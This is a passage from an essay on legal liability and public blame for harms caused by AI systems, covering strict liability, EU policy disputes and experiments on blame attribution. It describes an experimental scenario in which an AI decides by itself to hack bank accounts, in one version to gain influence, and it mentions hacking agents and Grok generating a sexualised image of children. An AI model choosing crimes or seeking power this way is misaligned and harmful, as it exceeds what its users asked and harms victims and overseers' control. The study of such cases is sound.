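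Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, while the Hugging Face attack involved data. Courts also tend not to apply it to common activities, which is why driving doesn't count as ultrahazardous even though it kills many people. The rule therefore probably wouldn't cover an office worker's use of a chatbot. Running hundreds of hacking agents in a test with few safeguards is much more like blasting, so the comparison works better for particular activities than for advanced AI in general.

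Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares strict liability for AI to the rule for tigers, whose owners in many places must pay for any injury even if they took steps to prevent it. He mentions three objections: strict liability might not work, it could restrict open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a company that must pay whenever an accounting firm misuses its model may prefer to do the accounting itself. The open-source objection is serious because someone who publishes a model for free earns nothing from its later uses and can't stop them, yet might have to pay for all the harm. Some people will think that is a good reason not to publish a dangerous model, but the rule would be harsh for a small and fairly harmless one.

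People who disagree on much else support holding AI companies liable. The legal scholar Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, favours strict liability because it would shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also supports liability, but objects to using it as a reason not to regulate. He is right that liability can't replace regulation, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns and damages can't undo deaths.

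### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Without imposing strict liability, the directive would have helped people suing over a company's fault by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume in some cases that the fault had led to the AI's harmful output.

In October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, we call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish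 member, answered that Europe already has a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the Commission, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, one of Jahangir's guests, counts Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, among the members who see gaps in the law.

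Kokalari's answer addresses only part of the complaint. Under the AI Act, officials can demand information from companies and fine them, but the fines go to the public budget, not to victims. Van Sparrentak's example isn't ideal either, because the Product Liability Directive will cover an exploding robot much as it covers an exploding charger. The strongest argument for a new law concerns harms the directive doesn't cover, such as a lost refund, or an attack on a business by agents that nobody has put on sale.

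### Paying without being to blame

A court can order a blasting company to pay for a neighbour's broken window even if the company was careful and did nothing wrong. The recitals to the Product Liability Directive similarly defend liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology. So having to pay the burned guest doesn't prove that the robot's maker was to blame. Somebody has to bear the cost of the burn, and the maker, unlike the guest, can spread it over the price of thousands of robots. A person could therefore accept Matthias's whole argument about blame and still support the directive.

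A finding of negligence is closer to a moral judgment, because the court must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. Rivers found Air Canada negligent, and that finding is better evidence of fault than the order to pay.

A ban on a defence doesn't show that the defence is always false, because legislators can have practical reasons for the ban. If engineers built a system that could bear blame, AB 316 would still prevent its developer from arguing in a Californian court that the system had acted on its own. That would be reasonable, since the system's guilt wouldn't make the developer any less guilty, and the victim might have no way to collect money from the system.

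A company can also be to blame for harm it has no legal duty to pay for. Under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective merely because a better one is on the market, though a company that sells the worse one may still owe its customers an explanation. Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. If the pan falls on the guest in the eleventh year, she will usually get nothing under the directive, but a maker that designed the robot carelessly is still just as much to blame.

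## Do people blame developers less when a system is more autonomous?

A developer can deserve blame for a harm even if the public blames someone else, so experiments on whom people blame can't settle who deserves it. The people of Thasos, for example, blamed a statue for killing a man, and hardly anyone now thinks the statue deserved blame. The experiments still matter because jurors, customers and voters act on their own judgments.

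### The chatbot that hacked a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. In the basic scenario, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45.

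The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told it to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When he asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, the ratings were 50 for Brown and 74 for the AI. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would bring it influence, and the ratings were 49 and 73. So people shifted blame from Brown to the AI when it chose the crime, but letting it choose the goal as well made little further difference.

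None of these stories mentioned a developer. The fourth experiment, with 159 people, added one who was at fault in both versions:

| Story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack. The developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. | 88 | 49 | 78 |
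| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack. The developer had not done enough security testing. | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The developer's two ratings differed by 0.15 standard deviations (an effect size, d, of 0.15), which could be due to chance. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For the user, d was 1.8.

Participants rated the developer who had seen the test results as better able to foresee the harm (81) than the one who hadn't tested enough (62). But they blamed the two about equally, which fits the idea of culpable ignorance. Some interviewees in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) blamed the developer as the source of anything the technology might do, though others blamed users for not walking away.

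Adding the developer seems to have reduced the user's blame more than the AI's. In the story where the AI chooses to hack, Brown's blame fell from 50 to 36, although in this version he also left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, which could be chance. But the two drops did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that people take blame from the user rather than from the AI.

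The experiment also can't isolate how autonomy affects the developer's blame, because the two stories differ in other ways. In the second, the AI has more autonomy, but the developer has also committed a different fault and there is no malicious user to blame. Perhaps autonomy lowered the developer's blame and the absence of a malicious user raised it by the same amount. We can still conclude that people readily blame a careless developer even when the AI chose the crime. Carro and Lagnado didn't ask about a developer who had done everything right, which was the case that concerned Matthias.

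### Working with a machine

People sometimes shift responsibility from the machine to a human instead. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to consider a two-member team that processes bank loans and makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story shows which member caused it. Some participants considered a team of two humans, and others a team of a human and an AI.

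In four experiments, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people, participants held a human more responsible when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. The difference was between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71. It appeared for both a harmless filing error and irresponsible lending. It also appeared when participants imagined being the human, although people usually tend to shift blame onto others. In the first experiment, they gave themselves 48 points of responsibility if they had worked with an AI and 41 if they had worked with a person.

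Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, because it works within limits and instructions set by others. In their second experiment, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for the effect. In later experiments, they found no support for two other explanations, that people felt threatened by the AI or that they thought it had less of a mind. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four experiments.

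The extra responsibility went to the loan officer, not to the company that built the AI. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. So even when people see a machine as a mere tool, they may blame whoever was using it instead of its maker.

### Why the results differ

Although their results seem to conflict, in both sets of experiments people blamed the party they thought had made the choice. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had made the decision, and blame moved to the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues left participants to guess, and blame moved to the human, apparently because participants guessed that the AI had little freedom.

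Other studies broadly fit this explanation. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that people blamed drivers more than they blamed the users of autonomous vehicles that did the same harm. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a human who reviewed a legal decision with an AI's help. They held the reviewer less responsible when the AI had a larger role. But the descriptions also varied in how much authority the reviewer had to inspect and override the AI's advice, and people would hold a reviewer less responsible for a decision the reviewer had less power to change.

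People may assign blame based more on what each party did wrong than on whether it is a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and they blamed humans and machines about equally. Carro and Lagnado, by contrast, found that people gave a blame score of 94 to a human who chose to hack a bank and 74 to an AI that made the same choice. In their stories, one party was following the other's instruction, and people may think a human is freer than a machine to interpret an instruction decently.

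The way researchers ask about blame also affects the answer. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used scenarios based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photos of African Americans as gorillas. The first study had 180 participants, and some of the experiments gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people blamed an AI more when they thought it had a humanlike mind. They also tended to blame the company less if they had to divide the blame among the parties, but not if they rated each party separately.

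This difference arises partly because someone dividing 100 points can only give the AI a share by taking it from somebody else. Blame isn't a fixed sum, so separate ratings better measure whether people excuse the developer. Even with separate ratings, blaming one party can lead people to blame another less. Meier and colleagues found this in their third study, whether the other party was human or machine.

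### Jurors who blame the machine

Juries often have to divide fault into percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases such as an AI leaking a manuscript or deleting business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave 65% of the fault to the AI that deleted the data and wouldn't blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another blamed the AI a little for leaking the manuscript but thought "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

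The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the company had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55%.

This was an extreme case, but in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the company took on less than the AI's whole share, and the victim or the user took on more of the blame. That standard is demanding because it counts jurors who merely scaled up everyone's share in proportion. If we allow for such scaling, the number falls to 26 out of 95.

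These shifts could cost victims money. Suppose the victim in the extreme case lost $100,000, in a state that deducts the victim's share of the fault. The victim could recover $90,000 if the company had taken over the AI's share, but $75,000 under the juror's second verdict. California's AB 316 stops a company from defending itself by saying that its AI acted on its own, but jurors may still think it did, and then they may not give the AI's share of the blame to the company.

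### The incentive to call a system independent

If people blame a company less when they think its AI acted independently, the company gains by describing the AI that way. The essay replying to Danks and Kirby raised the concern that companies would design their systems vaguely to avoid blame, but changing the wording would be easier. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous if a system is said to have "decided". It adds that calling products intelligent or agentic helps sell them, which already gives companies a strong reason to do it. So a company that talks this way might escape some blame even if that isn't its aim.

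Petersen and Almor (2025) tested such wording in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version presents Dr. A.I. as an instrument the company created.

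Petersen and Almor report that students held the company less responsible when the wording made the AI an agent (p = 0.036), based on a statistical model that adjusts for the students' experience with AI. Without that adjustment, the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher when the AI was an agent (72 out of 100) than when it was an instrument (69). Because the finding depends this much on the analysis, it needs a larger replication.

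The other evidence is mixed. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people held an AI more responsible for a work of art when the story described it as an artist rather than an artist's tool. In a study by Mello and colleagues, 430 people read about an AI home assistant that did good and bad things. Those who held the AI more responsible tended to hold its maker less responsible, a strong correlation (r = −0.68). But a correlation can't show that describing the assistant as humanlike led anyone to excuse the company. A Vanderbilt University thesis, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, found that describing an AI medical adviser in human rather than mechanical terms had no significant effect on how people assigned responsibility.

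These experiments varied the grammar of a story or how human an AI seemed. None of the experiments described here compared a system that learned its behaviour with one whose developers wrote it. We therefore can't tell from them how well a developer could avoid blame by saying that the system learned the behaviour by itself and nobody at the company put it there.

Emphasizing a system's autonomy might even lead people to blame its developers more. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people who stressed the AI's own part in a decision blamed its developers more, while people who rejected the idea of blaming machines tended to blame developers less. Perhaps some people are more willing to blame everyone involved. But a company that says its taxi makes its own decisions is also admitting that it put a machine on the road without fully controlling it, and people may blame the company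 for that.

Developers probably have the strongest incentive to call a system independent when someone has to divide a fixed total of blame, as a jury does. There is little good evidence that doing so protects them when people can blame the system and its developers separately.

### Imagined harms and real ones

People who read a short story about a harm may not react as they would to a real one. The story tells them what happened and who was careless. In Carro and Lagnado's second developer story, for example, experts say that proper testing could have anticipated the failure. After a real accident, the company usually knows more than anyone else about its testing and may dispute such a claim. Participants also have nothing to lose. Someone imagining being a loan officer may accept responsibility, but a real loan officer whose job is at risk might blame the AI.

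Real verdicts can't easily fill the gap. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an AI is never among the parties to whom a jury assigns fault, so the verdict doesn't show whether jurors blamed the AI or which party they assigned that blame to instead.

Outside the laboratory, an AI's own output can also become part of the argument about who is to blame. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls. A post from Grok's account then said "I deeply regret an incident" and added that xAI was reviewing the matter. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* reports that Reuters journalists apparently mistook this for a company statement. xAI's press office had sent them only the stock reply "legacy media lies". Readers who saw the post could easily have thought that xAI had apologised, but the company had neither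 apologised nor explained anything.
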